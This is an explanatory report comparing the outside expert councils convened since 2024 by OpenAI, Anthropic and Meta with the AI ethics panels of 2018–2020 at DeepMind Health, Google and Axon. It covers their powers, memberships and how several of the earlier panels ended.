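# How expert councils at frontier AI companies since 2024 differ from the AI ethics boards of 2018–2020

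## What is an AI company's advisory council, and which ones are being compared?

An advisory council is a group of outsiders whom a company convenes for advice that it does not have to follow. The members keep their main jobs elsewhere and meet the company's staff from time to time. Between 2018 and 2020, several technology companies had outside panels on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The best known, at Google, lasted little more than a week. Since 2024, three developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) have convened different-looking councils, on subjects that include mental health, national security and cyber risk. These developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

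In this report, "earlier panels" are the bodies active in 2018–2020, and "newer councils" are those convened since 2024. The earlier panels were mostly ethics boards, advisory bodies meant to judge whether a company's technology, or some use of it, was morally acceptable. The newer councils more often advise on an applied field. It is an open question whether this gives their members more say over what the company does or mainly helps the company keep the confidence of regulators, customers and the public.

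When OpenAI described plans for its well-being council in 2025, it said that the experts would advise on product, research and policy decisions but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (OpenAI, 2025), which introduced the members, repeated the point. In *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025), the economist Anton Korinek described a similar role on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, whose members offer guidance on research and feedback on the company's economic impact assessments. Such advice may change a great deal or nothing, but if the company disagrees with it, the members have no further recourse within the company.

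### Bodies that resemble councils but have different powers

AI companies also have internal review committees, board committees and, in a few cases, outside bodies with binding authority, meaning the formal power to block, delay or require a company decision. News coverage often groups them all together as oversight, and they are easy to confuse with advisory councils.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal review committee. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then chief executive Sam Altman or his stand-in decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The group resembles an advisory council because it can only make recommendations, but it works inside the company as a regular step in the release process.

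OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more power. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a public mission alongside its owners' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions that OpenAI accepted in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a parallel settlement with Delaware. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The campaign group Not For Private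 Gain (2026) considers that rule the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained.

There are doubts about how independently the committee can act. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for people who sit on both boards not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

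Anthropic also has a directors' committee, which covers safety and risk. In late October 2026, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Although neither works for Anthropic, they differ from advisers on an expert council because, as directors, they vote on the company's business and owe it legal duties.

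Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to classify because it both advises the company and chooses directors. Anthropic says the trustees advise the board and leadership on getting the benefits of advanced AI and limiting its risks. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the Trust also holds a special class of stock, Class T. This stock has no economic rights and no vote on general stockholder matters, but it gives the Trust the power to elect and remove four of the seven directors, a majority of the board. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, counted four in October 2026, the fifth having left in August to become an Anthropic executive.

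That power over the board has limits. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The Trust also lacks full control over one of its own four seats. When the trustees choose the "designated" director for that seat, or remove that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the employees kept a designated director in place against the trustees' wishes, that director and the three elected by the founders would hold four of the seven seats.

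Accounts differ on whether the Trust can stop a particular decision. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reports that the Trust can block important decisions, on terms that Anthropic had not then disclosed. The cover of the prospectus, which followed four days later, describes only the Trust's power over directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker after the filing that he had seen no explicit requirement for a decision such as releasing a dangerous model to go to the board. The safest reading is that the trustees have firm power over a release only indirectly, because they can replace directors who handle it badly.

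Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is both a trustee and a member of the national security council described in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. As a trustee, Fontaine can help remove a director, but as a council member he can only offer an opinion, perhaps to the same executives.

Meta's Oversight Board has narrower binding authority. It hears appeals about whether particular posts should stay up on Meta's platforms, and its charter requires Meta to carry out the ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond to the Board's recommendations on wider policies but need not follow them. The Board began hearing cases in 2020, within the period of the earlier ethics boards, but it deals with content moderation and has no vote on whether Meta releases an AI model.

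Sorting bodies by formal authority shows who could win a disagreement on paper, but the outcome can differ in practice. OpenAI's board had the authority to fire Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors behind the firing were leaving the board. Similarly, a council without any vote may still influence executives who want its help.

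### The cases

This comparison covers bodies that an AI company set up, with members from outside the company, to give it non-binding advice on AI. The table lists the main ones. Companies tend to publicise a council's launch more than its later activity, so for some of the newer councils the last column gives only the latest date at which public sources show the council still existed.

| Group | Body | Company | Founded | Subject | Latest known status |
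|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Independent Reviewers of DeepMind Health | DeepMind (owned by Google) | 2016 | DeepMind's work with British hospitals | Ended after Google absorbed the health unit, a move announced in November 2018 |
| Earlier | AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board | Axon | April 2018 | AI in police equipment | Most members resigned in June 2022 |
| Earlier | Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Google | March 2019 | Ethical questions across Google's AI work | Dissolved in April 2019 |
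| Newer | AI advisory group | Meta | May 2024 | AI products and strategy | Two of its four members became Meta directors in 2025 |
| Newer | Economic Advisory Council | Anthropic | April 2025 | Labour markets, growth and the wider economy | Ten members in place by June 2025 |
| Newer | National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council | Anthropic | August 2025 | Government and defence uses of AI | Members in place at launch in August 2025 |
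| Newer | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | October 2025 | Mental health and healthy use, especially by teenagers | Working with OpenAI in February 2026 |
| Newer | Frontier Risk Council | OpenAI | Announced December 2025 | Cyber security | Announced as a plan |

The founding dates of the newer councils are the dates they were announced, which is not always when the advice began. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications* dates the economic council's debut to 28 April 2025, and the national security council followed on 27 August. OpenAI presented its well-being council on 14 October, but had been consulting many of the same experts informally since earlier in the year, and still cited their help in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The Frontier Risk Council is the least documented. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high"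 cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the plan on 10 December 2025, and OpenAI wrote that it "will be establishing" the group.

DeepMind's health reviewers and Axon's ethics board fit the rule less well than the other cases. DeepMind set up its reviewers in 2016, before the period begins, but they were still publishing in 2018, and their end is related to that of Google's panel. Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces and has never been a frontier AI developer. This report includes it because its board left one of the fullest public records of any company's ethics panel, and dropping it would leave only bodies connected to Google.

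Meta's 2024 group is the loosest fit, since it advises on products and strategy and nobody presented it as a check on anything. This comparison includes it because leaving out every body with a commercial purpose would make the newer councils look more concerned with safety than they are as a group. Any argument for excluding it as ordinary business advice would also count against Anthropic's national security council, whose remit includes helping the company find and develop high-impact applications for government. Reuters described that council's launch as an attempt to deepen ties with Washington and its allies.

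OpenAI's Global Physician Network falls just outside this definition. OpenAI describes it as a broader pool of doctors that works alongside the well-being council, and drawing on individual doctors for help is not quite the same as convening a group to advise. The network's clinicians are still outsiders, and some of them help shape and test how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, so they may well have more contact with the product than council members do.

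### Four alleged differences

The usual account of how the two groups differ makes four claims, all of which need testing. One is that the earlier panels drew on ethicists, lawyers and public figures with general views about technology, while the newer councils recruit specialists in one applied field, such as adolescent psychology or cyber defence. Another is that the mandate has shrunk from whether a technology is acceptable at all to how to handle one practical area. The table gives some reason for caution about the second claim. Google's council had a very broad subject, but the DeepMind reviewers dealt with one company's health work and Axon's board with policing, and both subjects are at least as narrow as the effect of AI on the economy. People who think of the earlier panels as broad may be thinking mostly of Google's.

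The claim about publication is that the earlier panels published their own findings, whereas the newer councils advise the company in private and the company chooses what to report. Google's panel did not last long enough to test this, so the contrast rests on the DeepMind and Axon bodies. The remaining claim, about founding pressure, is that companies created the earlier panels in response to moral objections from staff, campaigners and the press, and the newer councils with lawsuits, regulators and government customers in mind. This is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because a council can launch a few weeks after a lawsuit or scandal without being a response to it.

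Eight bodies are too few for statistics, and they are not independent, since Anthropic and OpenAI account for four of the five newer councils. The table also doesn't list every panel from the earlier period. SAP, the German business-software company, appointed an outside AI ethics panel in 2018, for example. People tend to remember the panels that broke up in public, which makes the period look more like a failure than it may have been.

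A more serious problem is that no company appears in both halves of the table. The earlier panels belonged to Axon, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, and the newer councils belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect what companies learned from the first panels, or only the difference between a police-equipment maker and the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The cleanest test would be to compare a 2019 ethics board with a 2025 specialist council at the same company.

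## What did the earlier ethics panels do, and how did they end?

Three of the earlier panels have enough of a public record to follow from start to finish. DeepMind Health's reviewers wrote two long reports before the company disbanded the panel. Google's council never met. Axon's board persuaded the company to hold back one product, and most of the board later resigned over another.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

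In July 2015 DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, started working with the Royal Free, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Their project was Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when blood tests suggest sudden kidney damage. The app contained no AI and only displayed the output of a standard NHS formula on a phone. But to test it, the Royal Free gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients. In April 2016 *New Scientist* criticised the arrangement, and other media followed.

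By then DeepMind had probably already announced a panel of nine outside reviewers. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) dates the announcement to February 2016, when DeepMind founded its health unit, but the Science Media Centre puts the invitation in June 2016, two months after the article. DeepMind (2017) wrote that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", while Research Professional News reported that it set up the panel in response to concerns about the Royal Free project. Even if the February date is right, DeepMind had just received 1.6 million patient records and could probably have expected criticism.

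Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, picked the reviewers personally and had worked with none of them before. He wanted people who would "yell at us" and gave them unusually open terms. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. They set their own agenda and elected their own chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. Their only obligation was to publish a report every year.

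DeepMind also gave the reviewers £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and they could hire whomever they wished. When they spent £59,315 in the first year, DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. The reviewers themselves worked unpaid as a mark of independence, but by the time of their first report they said the workload made this unsustainable.

The reviewers needed the budget because they could not test a data centre themselves. They hired a security firm, which spent two weeks testing DeepMind's systems and found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium. An ergonomics consultancy found, among other things, that clinicians could not use the app's screens while wearing surgical gloves. The medical royal colleges helped the reviewers find specialists, who judged whether each project was likely to help patients.

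The most contested question was the transfer of patient records, on which the reviewers consulted a law firm, Mills & Reeve. The firm advised that DeepMind had only processed the data on behalf of the Royal Free hospital, which would therefore be responsible for any breach of data protection law. In July 2017, the same week the reviewers published their first report, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act.

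medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, thought the reviewers had let DeepMind off too lightly. It complained that DeepMind accepted no responsibility and that the reviewers seemed happy with that. This is a little unfair, because the report did criticise the vagueness of the original agreement with the hospital. But once the lawyers had placed the legal duty on the Royal Free, the reviewers declined to say more about the records until the Commissioner had finished.

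At the press briefing, one reviewer gave the impression that the Streams app used AI, and DeepMind had to correct this afterwards. Quartz took this as a sign that even the company's own reviewers did not clearly understand its work after a year of access. The written report describes the app correctly, so the reviewer may simply have misspoken.

In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, published the same day as the report, Suleyman and King (2017) promised a series of changes. The clearest improvement came in DeepMind's dealings with patients and the public, which the reviewers had criticised. A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) called this the area of "most radical transformation", and pointed to a new patient user group and a summit with the public. The reviewers deserve only part of the credit, because DeepMind had also admitted,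 in its response to the Commissioner's ruling, that it had built a tool for clinicians without making itself accountable to patients, and that it needed to do better.

The second report, in June 2018, was much broader. It set out 12 principles for any company in health technology, including reasonable profits, open competition and obedience to the spirit of tax law. DeepMind agreed to let the reviewers judge it against the principles every year. The reviewers also asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money, and warned against locking hospitals into systems they could not easily leave. Their sharpest question was whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could one day order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. They recommended finding ways to make public commitments hold even after a change of leadership or a decision by the owners.

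King (2018) replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, promising more work on the business model, the clarity of contracts, user testing, data governance and public engagement. King listed no measures to protect DeepMind's promises from its owner.

The same report recorded new terms for the panel. Reviewers would receive £6,157 a year and would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. The reviewers agreed to all of these terms. The notice requirement did not let DeepMind block publication, and the fee addressed the panel's own complaint about unpaid work. Control over appointments was a bigger concession, because it would have let the company decide, over time, what kind of critics it faced.

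DeepMind had little chance to use that control. On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, it announced that its health unit would move to Google, and the panel was to be closed. A company spokesperson quoted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* said that the panel had suited a British entity and was unlikely to be the right structure for a global effort. That may well have been true, but it didn't justify having no panel at all, and the questions about Alphabet had just become more pressing. The move took about ten months, according to Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google with some NHS partnerships* (2019). The reviewers had been free to say almost anything about DeepMind, but the company could close the panel without breaking any promise they could enforce.

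### Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council

Google announced a council of its own four months later. The council followed a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against Google's part in it. The company then gave up the work and wrote a set of AI Principles on how it would use the technology, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. The principles, published in June 2018, ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. They left many hard cases unresolved, such as which uses of face recognition to allow.

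Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, introduced the company's external advisory council on 26 March 2019 to complement its internal processes. His announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), listed eight members and four meetings planned for that year, starting in April. According to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*, the council's purpose was to avoid another backlash like the one over Maven.

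These terms were much weaker than those of the DeepMind reviewers. According to Futurism, the members were unpaid. They could share general lessons from the discussions in their own work, but Google was to publish the planned report. Walker's announcement mentioned no budget for outside experts and no right to see particular documents or projects. The Japan Times (2019) quoted Walker as wanting to see what agenda the members would set, which suggests that much was still undecided.

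The best evidence of what the council would have done is *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who was a member. She writes that the first meeting was to "stress test" Google's draft policy on face recognition. This was to take a whole day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from its members all year. Showing outsiders a draft was promising because Google could still change it, though we can't know whether it would have.

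When Bryson asked people at Google how they had chosen the members, they said they had looked for knowledge the company lacked, a broad spread of people, and a readiness to be critical while still listening to others. Walker's announcement listed only names and qualifications, not these criteria. Even the members learned late who else was on the panel, and Bryson had not looked closely at the list before the public argument began.

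That argument ended the council in less than a week. The Logic's *Google’s brand new AI ethics council is already falling apart* noted that Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, stepped down on Saturday 30 March, saying the council was not the "right forum" for the ethical issues. On Monday 1 April, Google employees published an open letter calling for the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, reported that they objected to her stated views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. The copy in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 Googlers as its authors.

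The signatories also argued that AI does the most harm to groups that already face discrimination, and that a body meant to prevent such harm should put representatives of those groups at its centre. The person at Google who took credit for choosing James had defended the choice as "diversity of thought". In the passage that Boing Boing (2019) reprinted, the employees called this a weaponization of the language of diversity. So the two sides disagreed about what the council was for. Google wanted to hear views that it would not hear in-house, whereas the signatories thought a seat on the council endorsed the views of whoever held it.

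Some AI researchers also wanted Google to remove Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because she had worked on US military drones. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* reports that her appointment reopened the dispute over military AI. The choice must have looked careless at best to employees who had spent the previous year fighting a drone contract, though Google may have wanted someone with first-hand knowledge of the technology.

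On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google dissolved the council before it had given any advice. The employees had asked Google to remove only one member. In a note added to Walker's announcement, Google said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Outside experts mostly blamed the design. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one* collected their suggestions. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish how they choose an ethics board's members and what the board is for. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that change so quickly. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, thought such a body needed the authority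 to refuse projects.

Bryson answered this kind of criticism by saying that Google had never meant the council to be an ethics board or to control the company. On that view, the protest mainly let Google keep a face recognition policy that no outsider had tested.

I find the case for publishing the selection criteria convincing, but I doubt that this alone would have saved the council. The signatories understood why Google had picked James and rejected the reason. A veto might have made the fight worse, since membership matters more when a council can stop a product. A company that wants its advisers to have both a wide range of views and real power probably has to settle the membership with its critics before the launch, and Google had not even introduced the members to one another.

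### Axon's AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board

Axon also met opposition at the start, but its board got past it. In April 2018 the company was considering face recognition for its body cameras. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) reported that the new board's first meeting had already drawn a backlash involving more than 40 civil rights, technology and other groups. The board therefore began with an obvious question to answer, whether the cameras should have face recognition, and its critics would notice if it avoided the question.

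Axon committed to one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, served as the board's staff. It organised the meetings, did research and drafted the reports, as its *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board* explains. Board members with full-time jobs elsewhere may not be able to produce reports without that kind of help. The Policing Project's founder, Barry Friedman, was an original member of the board and later its chair.

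The first report came out in June 2019, after a year of meetings. The Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explained how the board worked and set out a four-step method for weighing a product's benefits against its costs. It then turned to face recognition. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* describes the three techniques that the board distinguished:

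- face detection, which finds a face in an image;
- face re-identification, which finds the same face each time it reappears in a video;
- face matching, which identifies a person by comparing the face with photos in a database.

These distinctions matter because a camera company might want the first technique only to blur bystanders' faces, while the third lets an officer identify a stranger. The board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough for body cameras and was particularly concerned about uneven accuracy across race and gender. It called on Axon not to develop face matching products, on body cameras or otherwise. The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* records that Axon agreed.

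Axon's own wording was narrower. Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, promised not to commercialise face matching on body cameras "at this time", according to Complex. Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* explains that the board's members had only begun to discuss whether the technology could ever be justified on body cameras, and expected to return to the question.

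Even with these limits, this is the clearest case from the period of a company following its outside panel on a major product. What Axon would have done without the board is less clear, because Smith also cited the technology's limitations, and a company might well hold back a feature that does not work reliably. The board certainly added a public record, so anyone could compare Axon's later products with the board's reasons and Smith's promise.

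The second report dealt with automated number-plate readers, cameras that log passing vehicles. Axon was then considering entering that market, as The ALI Adviser noted. The board called on federal, state and local governments to regulate the readers, and planned to draft a model law. Policing Project's *Second Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* also recommended that manufacturers and police act without waiting for legislation, by limiting the use of the readers for minor offences and strictly limiting how long they keep the data. A third report followed.

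Axon and its ethics board clashed over a drone that could fire a Taser, which they had been discussing for more than a year. According to Input, the version the members saw was for police to use only when it might save an officer from using a gun. WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* reported that a majority of the board still opposed the idea both times it came up.

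In May 2022, gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 21 at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Just over a week after the Uvalde shooting, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company would station the drones at likely targets, including schools, and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. Friedman told WIRED that Axon had never asked the board to review any scenario involving schools. The live surveillance was also new to the board.

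The members heard about the announcement shortly beforehand and, in their words, "pleaded with the company to pull back". Smith argued in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that the drone could save lives and that the public needed to discuss the idea. That is a reasonable case for publishing a proposal, but it doesn't explain why Axon didn't consult the board first, as it had committed to do. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accuses the company of bypassing that commitment.

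Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) counts 13 people on the board at the time, while Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, counts 12. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company and had seen this happen for a time, but had now lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner.

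Axon paused the project at about the same time as the resignations, and accounts differ on which came first. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that the company halted work after the resignations. Al-Sibai writes that members resigned even though Axon was already pulling the plan. There was also a public outcry, and EFF (2022), a digital rights group that had a staff member on the board, thanked people who had protested on social media as well as the members who resigned. The board's open opposition probably helped to stop the drone, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the outcry. Smith spoke of pausing the project rather than cancelling it.

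The members had no vote, so they relied on Axon's promise to consult them and on the embarrassment they could cause by leaving. Axon did not keep that promise when its chief executive was in a hurry. Leaving worked better, at least in the short run, but the board lost most of its members and its working relationship with Axon. Former members published a report on the drone plans. Axon later convened a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

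### Panels that attracted less attention

Other panels of the period had no such public ending, and far less is known about what they did. SAP's panel came with a set of guiding principles for AI and drew much less attention than Google's council. Yoti, a British company that makes software for proving identity and age, had a Guardian Council, which was the only panel similar to their own that DeepMind's reviewers could find in 2018.

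The most secretive panel was an AI ethics board that dates from Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. When Google launched its public council five years later, the journalist Sam Shead wrote in Forbes that the older board was still a mystery (excerpted in *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council*, Currier 2019). Because the board was secret, it avoided the kind of public fight that ended Google's council in nine days, but outsiders cannot tell how often it met or whether it ever changed a decision.

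## Who sits on the newer councils, and what subjects do they cover?

Four of the five newer councils have named their members. They have had 33 between them, none a philosopher or ethicist by profession. The earlier panels had hardly any ethicists either. Of their 26 members counted below, only Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher on Google's council, had made a career of ethics. The common view that specialists have replaced ethicists therefore overstates the change.

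Each person appears in one category, based on the career the company emphasised when introducing them or, where that is unclear, the job they held at the time. An ethicist is someone whose main work is philosophy or ethics. A clinician is someone who mainly treats patients, so a psychologist who mainly does research counts as an academic. Axon's membership changed over the years, and its count covers only the nine people who resigned in June 2022.

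| Body | Members counted | Ethicists | Others, by main career |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | 9 | 0 | 3 from politics or public services, 3 from charities or patient groups, 1 clinician, 1 investor, 1 medical editor |
| Google's council | 8 | 1 | 4 other academics, 2 former officials, 1 executive |
| Axon's board | 9 | 0 | 4 academics, 4 advocates, 1 researcher at an AI company |
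| Meta's advisory group | 4 | 0 | 4 executives or investors |
| Anthropic's economic council | 10 | 0 | 10 economists, mostly at universities |
| Anthropic's national security council | 11 | 0 | 11 former officials |
| OpenAI's well-being council | 8 | 0 | 5 academics, 2 from nonprofits, 1 clinician |
| OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council | None named at launch | – | Meant for cyber security practitioners |

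### Meta's advisory group

Meta's group consisted of Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce software company Shopify; Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub; and Charlie Songhurst, an investor who used to work at Microsoft. They were to advise Meta's management on AI technology and products. All four had run or funded technology companies, and none had made a career of studying how AI affects its users.

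Journalists quickly pointed out that all four were white men. Meta wanted commercial advice, so this objection is less serious than it would be if the group had been asked to look for harms, which people often miss when the harms fall on others. But most of Meta's users live outside North America and Europe, and four men with such similar careers may not have been the best judges of what those users want.

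Three of the four advisers have since taken roles within Meta. Songhurst and Collison became directors in the first half of 2025, and Friedman joined the staff that summer to help lead a new AI unit. Serving on the group may have worked as a trial for a bigger role, whether or not Meta planned it that way. The appointments are good evidence that Meta valued these people's judgement, but they left Lütke as the only outside adviser from the original four.

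### Anthropic's two councils

Anthropic chose economists for one council and former officials for the other. The economic council had ten members in June 2025, by Hendrick's count, including Korinek and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. According to Verdict, its work was to support the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how AI is changing employment and the economy, and to identify areas for further research. Anthropic also lists some members among the experts it consulted on how governments should respond to AI's effects on workers.

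Korinek has since taken leave from the University of Virginia to join the economics team at the Anthropic Institute (Waters, *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic launched the institute in March 2026 as an in-house group to study the risks and economic effects of advanced AI. An employee can probably see more of Anthropic's data than a council member can, and may have more say over its research, but cannot give the outside view that a council is supposed to provide.

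Anthropic's national security council has 11 members, according to *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* in Tom's Hardware. They include former senators and former leaders from the defence, energy and justice departments and the intelligence agencies, according to Intelligence Community News. Others advised congressional leaders of both parties on national security. Two of the best known are Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

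Richard Fontaine is the hardest member to classify because he runs a think tank but previously worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress. He counts here as a former official because Anthropic emphasised that government work when it made him a trustee.

The council covers how the US government and its close allies use AI in fields such as cyber security, intelligence analysis and scientific research. Its members are also meant to help Anthropic form partnerships with public bodies and, ExecutiveBiz reports, to support industry standards for national security uses. The group is a reasonable one for these tasks, since someone who has worked in an intelligence agency knows which jobs analysts would like to automate, and a former Justice Department official should know what surveillance law allows.

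Anthropic called the group bipartisan. Google had also wanted political variety in 2019, so it gave a seat to Kay Coles James, the head of a conservative think tank. Anthropic took a smaller risk, because Republicans and Democrats who have spent years working on national security tend to agree that the United States should have the best technology. They may well disagree about how the government should use Claude, but few are likely to argue that soldiers and spies should not use it at all.

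### OpenAI's two councils

Most of the eight people on OpenAI's well-being council study how technology affects mental health. David Bickham, of Boston Children's Hospital, researches how social media affects young people, and Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, studies how online technology can improve mental health. David Mohr, of Northwestern University, studies digital treatments for depression and anxiety. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College, also designs games meant to improve mental health. The fifth academic was Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford.

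Two members came from nonprofits. Mathilde Cerioli is the chief scientist of everyone.AI, which informs people about the opportunities and risks of AI for children. Robert Ross began as a paediatrician and later ran the California Endowment, a large health foundation. The eighth member, Sara Johansen, is a Stanford psychiatrist who founded a clinic for digital mental health. She is the only member counted here as a clinician.

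By June 2026 OpenAI's list had shrunk to six, without Johansen and Przybylski. OpenAI's announcement gave no reason. The change may have happened that spring, because Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* still described a group of eight after the start of March, but the journalist could easily have repeated the original number.

If the two have left, the council has lost a quarter of its members. Przybylski is known for arguing that the evidence of harm from screen time is weaker than many people believe, so the council may have lost a sceptic. Without Johansen it would also have nobody who mainly treats patients. Some of the remaining academics trained as clinical psychologists, and OpenAI can consult the doctors in its Global Physician Network. But a psychiatrist with a clinic probably hears at work how distressed patients are currently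 using ChatGPT, which a research psychologist may not know.

OpenAI named no members when it announced the Frontier Risk Council, but promised to "share more on the council soon". *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes the council as a group of experienced cyber defenders who would work closely with OpenAI's teams and advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse.

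It is unclear what became of the plan for a Frontier Risk Council. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, five months after the announcement, states that OpenAI may ask outside experts to help assess risks, test safeguards or advise its internal Safety Advisory Group on a release. The section on outside experts does not mention the council, but the council may still exist, since a general policy need not list every group the company consults.

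### Did specialists replace ethicists?

By profession alone, members of the newer councils differ very little from those of the earlier boards. DeepMind Health's reviewers included a kidney specialist, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, a former member of parliament and a venture capitalist. If a company announced such a group today, people would probably call it a specialist health council. Axon's nine board members included a computer scientist who works on face and image recognition, three law professors and Miles Brundage, then a researcher at OpenAI.

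Most members of Google's ethics council also came from outside philosophy. Besides the philosopher Floridi, it had a mathematician, two computer scientists, an economist who studies privacy, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Another member, William Burns, had been an American diplomat for more than three decades and later became director of the CIA. His deputy there was Cohen, a member of Anthropic's national security council, so the two councils drew on some of the same circles.

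James could be classed as either a former official or an advocate. The table counts James as one of two former officials because Google introduced James as a policy expert with long experience of government, but the employees who wanted James removed objected to James's advocacy.

The result depends on how strictly one defines an ethicist. Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist but has written about the ethics of AI for many years. Two of Axon's law professors, Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, study privacy and what technology companies owe the public. A looser definition that included such people would give the earlier panels at least half a dozen ethicists. The newer councils would gain fewer, but perhaps some. Cowen, for example, co-wrote a paper with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit on whether it is right to discount the interests of future generations.

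A bigger change is that the newer councils have few advocates. Four of the nine members of Axon's board worked for campaign groups or with communities affected by policing, including Jennifer Lynch of the digital rights group EFF. DeepMind's panel included people who campaigned for patients. Among the 33 members of the newer councils, only Cerioli and Ross come from nonprofits, and neither became known for opposing technology companies.

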